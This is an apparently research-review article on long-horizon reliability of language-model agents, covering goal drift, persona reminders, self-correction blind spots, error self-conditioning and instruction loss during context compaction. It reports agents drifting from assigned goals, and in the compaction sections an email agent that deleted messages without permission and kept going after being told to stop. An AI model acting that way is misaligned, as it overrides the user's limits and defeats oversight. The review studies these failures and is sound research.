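|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the goal | Adopted the new goal | Always followed the system prompt |
| GPT-5-mini | Returned to the goal | Adopted the new goal | Always followed the system prompt |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifted further | Kept the old goal | Next best after the GPT models |
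| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifted further | Adopted the new goal | Mostly followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Drifted somewhat | Kept the old goal | Mostly followed the user |

Dilution doesn't easily explain the test with the changed goal. The new goal replaced the old one at the top of the context, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, in line with their own 15 quarters of trading. Claude did adopt the new goal when it could write out its reasoning first. The reasoning may help by restating the system prompt's goal just before the decision, but the experiment didn't test this.

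Reasoning was less effective with GPT-4o mini's transcript. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it. The same thing happened when GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters and then failed to switch back. Most of the newer models spent new money on the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten quarters.

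Some of this "inherited drift" is therefore a failure to correct what another agent did. Menon and colleagues' score makes that failure more visible because it counts everything the fund holds, not just new purchases. GPT-5-mini corrected the portfolio only when the system prompt made explicit that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Most other models improved slightly or not at all with the clearer wording.

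The table also shows why a test of instruction priority is a poor guide to drift. Qwen3-235B did well when the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, but drifted when it continued GPT-4o mini's transcript. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to follow the user's instruction over the system prompt's, yet readily adopted a new system goal after 15 quarters of the old one. A priority rule applies when two instructions conflict. GPT-4o mini's trades show an assistant buying low-emission stocks but contain no instruction to buy them, so the rule may never apply.

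In a simulated emergency room, the same models recovered much better. The system prompt told them to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages from the administration and patient deaths pressed them to treat the sickest first. After continuing GPT-4o mini's transcript from the pressure test, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, with fewer tools and possible actions. They ran only five simulations per experiment in this setting. Drift here would mean treating patients by medical need, so drift isn't always harmful.

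### Reminders and when to give them

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instruction. In the dilution example, one repetition in a 50,000-token context would raise the instruction's share only from 2% to about 4%. If a reminder helps much at that length, it must do so for another reason, perhaps because it is close to the next reply or because it shows that the instruction still applies.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, the same four models rated how strongly the student showed each of 18 symptoms, without seeing the student's instructions. The ratings added up to a score between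 0 and 54.

Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last, so most of the assigned behaviour disappeared within 28 turns. The researchers tried repeating the full description of the student or giving a two-sentence reminder to stay in character. They did this either after turns 8, 16 and 24 or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from the first rating. In a further condition, another model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote two to four sentences on what the student should do differently. The program removed each reminder from the context after one reply.

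| Reminder | Timing | Final score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed schedule | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After measured drift | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed schedule | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | After measured drift | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | After measured drift | 18.9 | 87% |

All the reminders slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Repeating the full description worked somewhat better than the short reminder. Reminders triggered by measured drift came only after the drift had happened, and they had no reliable overall advantage over the fixed schedule. The drift-triggered conditions typically used four full descriptions or five short reminders, while the fixed schedule used three.

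Each reminder seemed to affect mostly the replies immediately after it. On the fixed schedule with short reminders, the score fell by an average of 4.8 points between ratings when there was no reminder, and by 0.6 when there was one. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the intervals without reminders include the steep early decline.

The 87% figure needs more caution. The model that wrote the specific corrections received the ratings on each of the 18 symptoms, and the researchers used the same symptoms to judge the result. A correction that told the student to fidget or lose track of the conversation would raise the score directly, even if the portrayal as a whole became no more convincing. Leins and colleagues describe this part of the study as exploratory and say the method's components need separate tests.

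Post-training may also contribute to the decline, along with dilution and the transcript. It gives a model a usual manner, generally orderly and agreeable, and a model playing a distracted student has to depart from that manner in every reply. When the description's influence weakens, the model may return to it. Leins and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that training toward socially desirable answers pulls models away from such characters, but their experiment can't separate this effect from the other causes.

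### Whether drift levels off

Some researchers argue that drift stops growing after a while. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a model's next-token probabilities were from GPT-4.1's at each turn, given the same conversation and the original goal. The measure, D, was the KL divergence between the two distributions.

In one test, models repeatedly rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a more conversational style and a personal anecdote. In the other, they played customers with a fixed aim, such as exchanging a keyboard, in conversations with a service agent. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B. Over about eight to ten turns, D fluctuated within a band without growing steadily. When the researchers reminded the simulated customers of their aim at turns 4 and 7, average D fell by 6% to 12%. Another model's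 ratings of how well the customers kept to their role and aim rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

Dongre and colleagues interpret this as an equilibrium, where some force pulls the model back when it has drifted too far. To test for such a force, they fitted the line

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ

When b is negative, D tends to fall when it is above the estimated equilibrium, −a/b, and rise when it is below. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated equilibrium was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. For the 70B model, it rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although the researchers say that reminders consistently reduce it.

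The fitted line is weak evidence of a restoring force. Adding Dₜ to both sides gives Dₜ₊₁ = a + (1 + b)·Dₜ, so when b is −1, the next value doesn't depend on the current one. Random variation around a fixed average would also give a b of about −1. The 70B model's b was −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them. The measurements show that D didn't keep rising over these few turns, but not that anything was holding it down. D also includes lasting differences in how the two models word things, which would be there from the first turn.

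In Leins and colleagues' conversations without reminders, the score dropped by roughly 8 points between the first two ratings and then by about 2.4 points per rating. It was still falling at turn 28, though it can't go below zero.

The two studies measured different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The conversation partners may also explain part of the difference. The service agent keeps asking about the keyboard, which brings the customer's goal back into the conversation, whereas the student's friend never mentioned the assigned symptoms. In a self-prompting loop, no user will bring the goal up again, so it can reappear near the end of the context only through a tool result, a reminder from the harness or the model's own output.

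## How a model treats its own earlier turns

When an agent runs without a person, it has written much of the text near the end of its context. The role tag on that text can influence the next reply if the model responds differently to a sentence tagged as its own than to the same sentence tagged as a user's. The content can also influence the reply, for example when the model builds on a wrong total or a bad plan. Researchers vary either the tag or the words while holding the other fixed.

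### One error under two tags

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave models the same wrong answer either in the assistant turn, which the model then continued, or in the user's message after the question, to which the model replied in a new turn. In Tsui's simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the wrong answer is 3. The model ended the turn without comment when the error was in its own turn, but replied that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message.

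Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in the model's turn) / P(right answer | error in the user's message)

Suppose a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 15% of the time when it is in the model's own turn. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.15/0.60, or 75%. A model that does equally well in both versions has a blind spot of zero, and one that does better with errors in its own turn has a negative blind spot. Dividing by the accuracy on errors in the user's message is meant to distinguish a model that can't solve the problem, which fails in both versions, from one that can solve it but doesn't look back, which fails only when the error is in its own turn.

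The benchmark has 286 trivial questions with obvious errors, 1,313 school mathematics problems in which GPT-4.1 inserted a faulty step, and 448 problems with errors that language models had actually made. Fourteen open models that don't reason before answering had an average blind spot of 64.5%. The average was 62.8% on tasks outside mathematics, such as logical deduction. Most closed models don't let a caller write the start of their turn, but Tsui tested two that do. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 52.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4%.

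The tested models hadn't written these errors, so the result may not carry over to their own mistakes. A model's own mistake is usually something it assigned a high probability, and it may also accept the same mistake in a user's message. Tsui tested this by taking errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presenting them to the same models as the user's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The blind-spot formula isn't useful here because the models had, by definition, corrected none of these errors in their own turns. They had the knowledge to catch at least that small share and didn't use it, but they may not have known enough to catch the rest. Tsui accordingly describes the 64.5% as a property of the experiment's design, not an estimate of how often models miss their own errors in use.

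The design also changes both the tag on the error and the model's position in the conversation. When the error is in the assistant turn, the model is partway through a reply, and when it is in the user's message, the model starts a new one. Starting a new reply may itself prompt the model to assess what came before. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### Why one word can set off a correction

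Training data probably explains the blind spot. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", in sets of training examples. In five widely used sets of ordinary answers, the median example had none, and at least 95% of examples had at most one. In two sets of answers from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. People who write example answers submit the finished version, so a model trained on these answers gets little practice in continuing after a mistake.

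To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from reasoning models, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. The benchmark is largely mathematical, but more than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own turn. Adding "Wait" raised that to 79.3%, and turning thinking on raised it to 89.4%. "Wait" works much like the opening of a reply. In ordinary text it often comes between a statement and a correction, so it makes a correction the likely continuation. But the benchmark contains only wrong answers, so these figures don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one. In the sycophancy tests described earlier, tuned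 models often gave up correct answers when a user objected.

Reasoning models, which produce such words without being prompted to, had small or negative blind spots. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model tuned on reasoning examples solved 88.9% of the school mathematics problems when the error was in the user's message and 91.6% when it was in its own turn.

Tsui also looked for the tag's effect on the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each problem, he recorded the model's internal state vector at the last token of the error in both versions and took the difference. He then averaged these differences and subtracted the average from the model's internal state while it processed an error in its own turn. The models then corrected errors more often, including on problems from the two sets he hadn't used to compute the average. With very strong steering, Llama sometimes wrote the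 marker for a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as if its own text had become a user's message. Adding "Wait" barely moved the internal state in this direction, so the word seems to work through a different mechanism.

### Moving a claim out of the model's reasoning

An agent's earlier turns are already complete, so the model has to go back to criticise them. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into an agent's reasoning as one of its own thoughts. They let the agent continue for two turns and kept only the problems on which it had not corrected the claim. They then asked it to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong intermediate result.

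In the baseline, this request was the only addition. In the other conditions, the researchers first repeated the claim verbatim as a user message, as the result of a calculator tool, or in a system message marked as memory. A language model then judged whether the agent had explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table shows how often the agent did so, as a percentage, for seven of the twelve combinations of model and task, with about 30 problems in each.

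| Model and task | Request only | Repeated as user message | Repeated as tool result | Repeated as memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0.0 | 93.3 | 26.7 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 0.0 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 16.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 40.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
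| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, mathematics | 53.3 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B with reasoning, mathematics | 76.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |

In ten of the twelve combinations, at least one new label raised the rate significantly, and the best label added between 23 and 93 percentage points. In the other two, the agent already identified most of the errors when simply asked to audit its reasoning. The memory label usually worked best in mathematics and the user message label in logic.

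Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues ran further tests with Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics. When they repeated the claim inside another of the agent's thoughts, the rate rose by only 6.7 points. When they set it apart with brackets, the word "NOTE" or a meaningless tag, the rate rose from 16.7% to between 33.3% and 40.0%. With the memory label, it rose to 70.0%. So a good part of the gain came from marking the claim as a separate item, and a somewhat larger part came from the new role. A general warning that earlier thoughts might contain errors, without repeating the claim, lowered the rate to 3.3%.

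Final answers did not reliably improve. The agents often recalculated and got the right answer without mentioning the wrong step, so a low rate in the first column doesn't mean the error did much harm. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check such claims but haven't learned to treat a piece of their own reasoning as something they can point to and reject.

A silent recalculation is good enough for a single question, but in a long run the wrong step stays in the transcript and nothing marks it as wrong. A harness that returns a model's note as a tool result relabels it in a similar way, so the model might scrutinize a wrong claim in a note more than the same claim in an assistant turn. But the tool label was the least reliable of the three, and it made almost no difference for Llama in mathematics. The gains would probably also be smaller on a typical run, because the agent had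 already let the error pass on all these problems.

### How models represent their own messages

If a role tag changes how a model responds to a sentence, the tag must change the vectors that the model computes for that sentence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, looked for such a difference in 25 open models from 14 developers. They placed the same neutral paragraph in an assistant, a user or a system message and measured the distances, D, between the three resulting vectors. For the assistant role they computed

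R = D(user, system) / ½ [D(assistant, user) + D(assistant, system)]

If the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 8 units from each, R is 0.25. A low value means the model represents the two outside sources similarly and its own role differently. The researchers also computed this ratio for the user and system roles. They say a model has a "self-index" if, in some layer beyond the first third of the network, the assistant's ratio is the lowest of the three for at least 80% of the test paragraphs. Thirteen of the 25 models had one.

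They then asked each model whether the model itself, the user or the system had written the paragraph. Seven models named themselves clearly more often when the paragraph was in an assistant message. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, gave itself as the answer with a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for other messages. All seven models were among the thirteen with a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the chance of all seven being in that group would be about 0.4%.

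In six of these models, the researchers also edited the eight directions in every layer along which the assistant and user versions differed most, giving the assistant version the user version's values. The models almost entirely stopped identifying the paragraph as their own, but could still report its last number and multiply two unrelated numbers. The reverse edit made models identify a user's message as their own more often, though in some cases only slightly. The researchers also tested the edits in a guessing game where the model had to act as the player who had chosen the secret number if the announcement was in its own message. They did not ask the model who had written the announcement, but when an edit changed the model's role, the change was in the predicted direction.

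The researchers wrote the paragraphs themselves, so a model that "recognises its own message" in this test is recognising a tag, not its own writing. In Qwen3.8-27B, the effect also depends heavily on formatting. The model's template adds an empty reasoning block to assistant messages. When Li and colleagues left this block out, the probability that the model claimed its message fell from 0.79 to 0.10 without reasoning. With reasoning, it still claimed 63% of its messages. They set aside the question of whether a model has experiences, and by "self" they mean only a model's ability to tell its own role in the conversation from the others.

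Models can misjudge who wrote a passage, and twelve of the 25 models showed neither a self-index nor any ability to recognise their own messages. The tag may still affect those twelve. A self-index requires the assistant version of a text to stand out from both other versions, but Tsui compared only the assistant and user versions, so the difference he found could exist in a model without a self-index. Neither study tested whether the self-index causes the blind spot.

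Architecture alone can't explain why some models have a self-index. Qwen3.8-27B has one, while Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which share its architecture, don't. Li and colleagues suggest that models acquire a self-index through reward training in an agent harness, where success depends on distinguishing their own actions from tool results and user messages. The researchers haven't tested this by comparing models from before and after such training.

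### How many steps before the first error

The other line of research leaves the assistant tag in place and asks how the content of earlier turns affects later ones. It needs a baseline for how a long run would go if earlier turns had no effect. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and that one error spoils the run. The probability of completing n steps is then pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define the horizon H as the length at which half the runs are still free of errors:

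H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At p = 0.99, H is 69 steps, and at p = 0.999 it is 693. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the second can work for about ten times as many steps.

The formula assumes that p stays constant. If the error rate instead starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with every step, fewer than half the runs are free of errors after 29 steps, even though accuracy at the 29th step is still above 96%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how sensitive the horizon is to a slow decline in accuracy.

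To test real models, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user sends one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. If "alarm" is paired with 88 and "coach" with −31, and the user sends "alarm" and then "coach", the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

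The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of 4 to 32 billion weights, which had to reply without thinking first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs by turn 15. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is too high for a model that was almost perfect on the first step. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones. The models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers, so the difficulty seems to come from having to keep the total up to date at the same time.

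### Histories with planted errors

Accuracy might fall over a run because the context gets longer or because it fills up with mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations by rewriting the history:

1. They replaced the model's earlier replies with totals written by a program.
2. They made a chosen share of these totals wrong, from none to all of them.
3. They let the model reply at turn 100 and counted the reply as correct if it had added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

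Because of the last rule, a model that carries an old mistake forward doesn't lose points for it again. Only a new mistake counts.

Even when the history contained no errors, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered accuracy. As the share of wrong totals in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and this additional drop is called self-conditioning.

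Larger models did better when the history was correct, and Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion weights, were almost perfect at turn 100. But their size did not stop them from making more errors when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the same ability that lets models learn a task from examples in the prompt also leads them to continue a pattern of mistakes.

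Self-conditioning starts only after the first error, so it affects the rest of the run but can't shorten the horizon H, which is measured up to that error. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first error, and a 5% chance afterward. About half the runs still complete 69 steps without an error, as they would at a constant 1%, but the average number of errors in 200 steps rises from 2 to about 6.5. Self-conditioning therefore matters most in work where one error is tolerable but a series of them isn't.

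Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic tasks, where people can disagree about whether a step was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read failed agent runs that other researchers had collected and annotated, and looked for agents that kept repeating a mistake. They estimated that such runs made up roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. In one case, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent may also repeat itself because it fails to find a better action, so these shares are only a rough guide to self-conditioning.

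### Thinking, self-checks and shorter histories

When Qwen3 models could think before replying, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many earlier totals were wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reward training may favor correct results over likely continuations. Alternatively, the set-up may have protected the models from earlier errors, because the harness deleted the thinking from earlier turns and the models' new thinking didn't refer to their earlier answers.

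Gemma3 models asked to reason step by step still made more errors after a faulty history. In that test, their earlier reasoning had to stay in the context, because they stopped reasoning without it. This makes the second explanation more plausible, but the Gemma3 models also hadn't been trained to think, as the Qwen3 models had. The protection that Sinha and colleagues found may be weaker in interfaces that keep a model's earlier thinking in the context, as some now do.

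Tsui's results agree with this, since reasoning models had little or no blind spot. But an agent that reasons may still fail to undo an earlier mistake. In the stock-market tests of goal drift, some reasoning models identified the right goal but kept unsuitable stocks that another agent had bought.

Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary, but this had limited benefit. Gemma3 models became more accurate at first, but the checks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models with thinking hardly improved, partly because they sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks.

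A sliding window worked better. The harness kept only the most recent turns, so the model saw fewer of its old mistakes. With Gemma3-12B, performance improved as the window got shorter. This task suits the method unusually well because the next answer depends only on the dictionary, the latest total and the new word. An agent debugging a program may need a result from 50 turns ago, which a short window would have dropped.

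All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how strong self-conditioning is in the frontier models of 2026. Thinking had already greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 without thinking managed no more than six with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 2,176. But a test of one reply can't show how a model responds to errors in its earlier turns.

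### A wrong count that persists

Overall accuracy can also hide differences between the parts of a task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, 400 records one at a time. For each record, the model had to state how many records it had received so far, repeat the record's code and add two numbers. If it had already seen the code, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's replies stayed in its context, and Serval scored each part separately over 20 runs.

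The count was correct in all 8,000 replies. Errors in copying the code and adding the numbers occurred at a low and fairly steady rate, although the data don't rule out a modest increase. But the rate at which runs had their first error involving duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

The increase had two sources. In the second half, some codes came back after 150 or 300 steps, and the model missed 28 of these 160 duplicates. It also reported new codes as duplicates 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first. It did not get worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier, so the additional misses came from the longer distances. The experiment can't separate the effects of elapsed time, context length and the number of stored codes, since all three grew together.

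Serval then had the harness add 10 to the count in one of the model's replies, at about step 100, before storing that reply in the history. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later. When every later message began with a reminder of the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

An old error can persist without causing new ones, which is different from self-conditioning. If a count is 10 too high and rises by one with each record, the total is wrong but the model is performing every update correctly. Under the scoring rule of Sinha and colleagues, every reply after the altered one would be correct. Similarly, an agent that has wrongly noted that a test passed could make no further mistakes and still reach a wrong result.

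The count was also easy to disturb. When Serval put irrelevant text before each message, all 20 runs developed counting errors, and most replies contained a wrong count. The text made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100. It had much less effect, if any, on copying and adding. In a follow-up with the same kind of text, 15 of 20 runs had counting errors, but none did when an exact reminder of the count came before each message.

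Not every reminder helped. When Serval repeated the full rules before every record, the model made an error with duplicates within 25 steps in all eight runs. The reminder that worked came from a program that had the correct count, but in most real tasks the harness has no access to the true state of the work. These results come mainly from one model with eight billion weights, and Serval doesn't claim to explain how the model keeps its count.

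### Conversations that don't recover

An early mistake in an ordinary conversation can have similar consequences. Laban and colleagues (2025) compared simulated multi-turn conversations with single requests on six kinds of generation task. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) reports that they found performance was 39% lower on average over several turns, mainly because the models became less reliable rather than less able. Serval summarises the same work as showing that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation. The blind spot and self-conditioning would both contribute to this, since the early answer stays in the transcript and the model seldom challenges it. But the 39% drop doesn't measure either effect, because it may also reflect the difficulty of handling a task over several messages.

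Javaji and colleagues had language models repeatedly revise their own work. After the first turn, the model received only its previous output and a request to improve it, without the original task. They ran 12 turns on 50 problems in each of three areas (programming, mathematics and scientific ideas), using GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b.

In programming, the stronger models did best on the first turn. When asked to make code faster, Claude passed the tests for 90% of problems on its first attempt. Pass rates then fell quickly, often to almost zero by the fourth turn, while the programs grew longer. When generating ideas, Llama soon began to repeat itself. By the last turn, fewer than 9% of its phrases were new, although its answers could be more than 16 times as long as at the start. When the request was for more novelty, 84% of Claude's phrases were still new.

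In mathematics, by contrast, Llama's accuracy rose from 6.9% to 40.5% over 12 turns, averaged over all the requests. It reached about 82% with a specific request, to explain each step in more detail, and about 34% with a vague one, to improve the solution. These figures are surprisingly high for such a small model on problems chosen for their difficulty. A Gemini model graded the answers, using the correct solution and all 12 turns, and the figures would be too high if it marked wrong answers as correct.

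The programming loop is in effect a sliding window of one turn, and unlike the window in the running-sum task, it removes information the model needs. Without the original request, the model can't check whether a change still meets it, so a revision may make the code faster or tidier but drop a requirement that the remaining text no longer mentions. The failures in programming therefore don't show that models spoil good code whenever they revise it.

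## When the model's own summary becomes its next instruction

Javaji and colleagues tested a programming loop in which the harness dropped the original request after the first turn. Compaction also deletes text, but the model first writes a summary of what to keep. From then on, the model works from its own description of the task.

### One compaction, step by step

RECAP, which Jiang and colleagues built to train agents on long tasks, compacts a history in four steps:

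1. The harness compares the length of the history with a fixed limit, which was 32,000 tokens in the main experiments.
2. When the history reaches the limit, the harness adds an instruction that pauses the task and asks for a "handoff summary for another agent". The summary should cover progress and decisions, important constraints and observations, the remaining steps, and any critical data. The model may not call tools in this turn.
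3. The model writes the summary, and the harness treats the whole response as the summary.
4. The harness builds a new history from the original task prompt, the summary, and the agent's last action with its result. It deletes everything else, including any earlier summary.

In the notation used earlier, the history hₜ becomes

h̃ₜ = (I, mₜ, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where I is the system prompt with the task and mₜ is the summary. At the next compaction, the model has the first summary in front of it but not the text that it replaced, so the new summary is partly a summary of a summary.

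RECAP's harness returns the summary in a user message, so a plan the model wrote comes back tagged as a person's request. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. A coding agent had to remove the calls to a function from one file but leave them in another. Its summary changed this to an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so, and the tests failed.

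Harnesses differ in when they compact and what they keep. Most wait until the context window is 90% to 95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's experiments with the open-source coding harness OpenCode, the new context held the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Unlike RECAP, this setup dropped the user's first message, so the rules in it survived only if the summary repeated them.

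### Deletion is not fading

A method that boosts attention can strengthen a faded instruction because its tokens are still in the context, but it has nothing to boost once those tokens are deleted. The model predicts from h̃ₜ, so if neither the summary nor the remaining messages contain any trace of the instruction, the probabilities are the same as if nobody had ever given it.

An instruction that survives compaction should, if anything, have more influence afterward, because the text around it is much shorter and it is closer to the next reply. But it has to survive every compaction. If each compaction keeps it with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and no other copy exists, it survives n compactions with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.35 for ten and 0.10 for 22.

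*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) separates the effect of deleting a rule from the effect of context length. In its benchmark, an agent receives a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, does some harmless work, and then gets a request that would break the rule. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it had the full context of 5,900 tokens. With a summary that omitted the rule, it broke it 60% of the time, and when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero. Because 5,900 tokens is a short context, this doesn't show that the model would have followed the rule in a very long one.

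### The inbox that was too large

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, described connecting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction", she wrote in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. The agent began deleting emails and continued despite three messages telling it to stop.

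The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* gives compaction as Yue's own explanation. Compaction can account for the missing instruction but not for the agent's failure to obey the new messages. A leftover "be proactive" instruction may also have been a cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying she had earlier deleted every such instruction she could find in the agent's text files, but might have missed one.

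In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident as an experiment. They gave gpt-oss-120b tools to list, read and delete emails, and made the same kind of request, along with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it using OpenClaw's compaction prompt. They then sent a scripted user message, such as "continue", that didn't authorise any deletion.

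The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) in which the summary had lost the instruction, and in only 2 of the 25 (8%) in which the summary kept it.

The researchers then reran the sessions from the same summaries but repeated the instruction in the first user message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of the original sessions, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional email and spam. Some deletions may have remained because repeating a lost constraint doesn't remove a wrong instruction like this from the summary.

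### What summaries leave out

Wang and colleagues call an instruction like Yue's a side constraint, meaning that it governs how the agent does the task and can be removed without changing the goal. To measure how often such constraints survive compaction, they wrote 15 of them, in five categories, and put each into 50 long histories from each of three settings (chat, tool use and web research). Most histories had about 100,000 tokens. After each history was compacted once, GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still contained the constraint. Its verdicts matched a person's on all 50 summaries in a sample.

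On average, across very different methods, 17% of the constraints survived. Keeping only the last five turns, or deleting individual tokens with a small classifier, preserved almost none. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on histories of 220,000 tokens, kept 98% in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst. Many of the histories are artificial. A typical chat history joins about 128 separate conversations, and a summariser might reasonably treat a constraint from the first as outdated. But retention was also low in the research histories, most of which were single unbroken runs.

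To test whether the losses changed behaviour, Wang and colleagues asked a model to choose between an action that respected the constraint and one that didn't. After compaction, the model chose correctly about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they added the constraint after the summary, the model chose correctly 94% to 98% of the time.

Several conditions affected survival:

- **Length.** In the tool-use setting, retention reached about 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as they got longer. The summaries stayed roughly the same size, so each part of a longer history had less room.
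- **Position.** Constraints near the end of the history, close to the request for a summary, usually survived more often.
- **Wording.** Calling the constraint important raised retention from 9% to 22% for one summariser, but no wording got any summariser above 39% in that comparison.

OpenClaw's summaries lost most constraints even though its compaction prompt has a separate heading for "Constraints & Preferences". Adding a request for every lasting constraint to another prompt improved retention in the chat setting, but it stayed below 40%.

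Salle and colleagues found much better retention in real coding sessions. They extracted 269 constraints that users had stated in 44 sessions with an agent, and had a language model check whether the next summary contained each one. The summaries contained 81% of them. These constraints belonged to the work in progress, and more than a third were requirements for a feature, which a summary of the work would naturally mention. The summaries omitted only 6.2% of these feature requirements. They omitted 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of limits on what to change, both about six times the rate for feature requirements.

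The same researchers tracked three rules through repeated compactions in ProgramBench, a test in which an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The rules forbid copying the original, using the internet, and basing the new program on the old one. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65, although the compaction prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

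By the tenth compaction, 36% of the rules were left, close to the 35% in the example above. But the losses slowed after the first summary, which left out 31% of the rules. At that rate, fewer than 3% would have been left after ten. The losses possibly slowed because a rule in the first summary is part of a short list of instructions, so the model can easily copy it into the next summary. Differences between models would also produce this slowdown. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries were missing an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4's and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex's.

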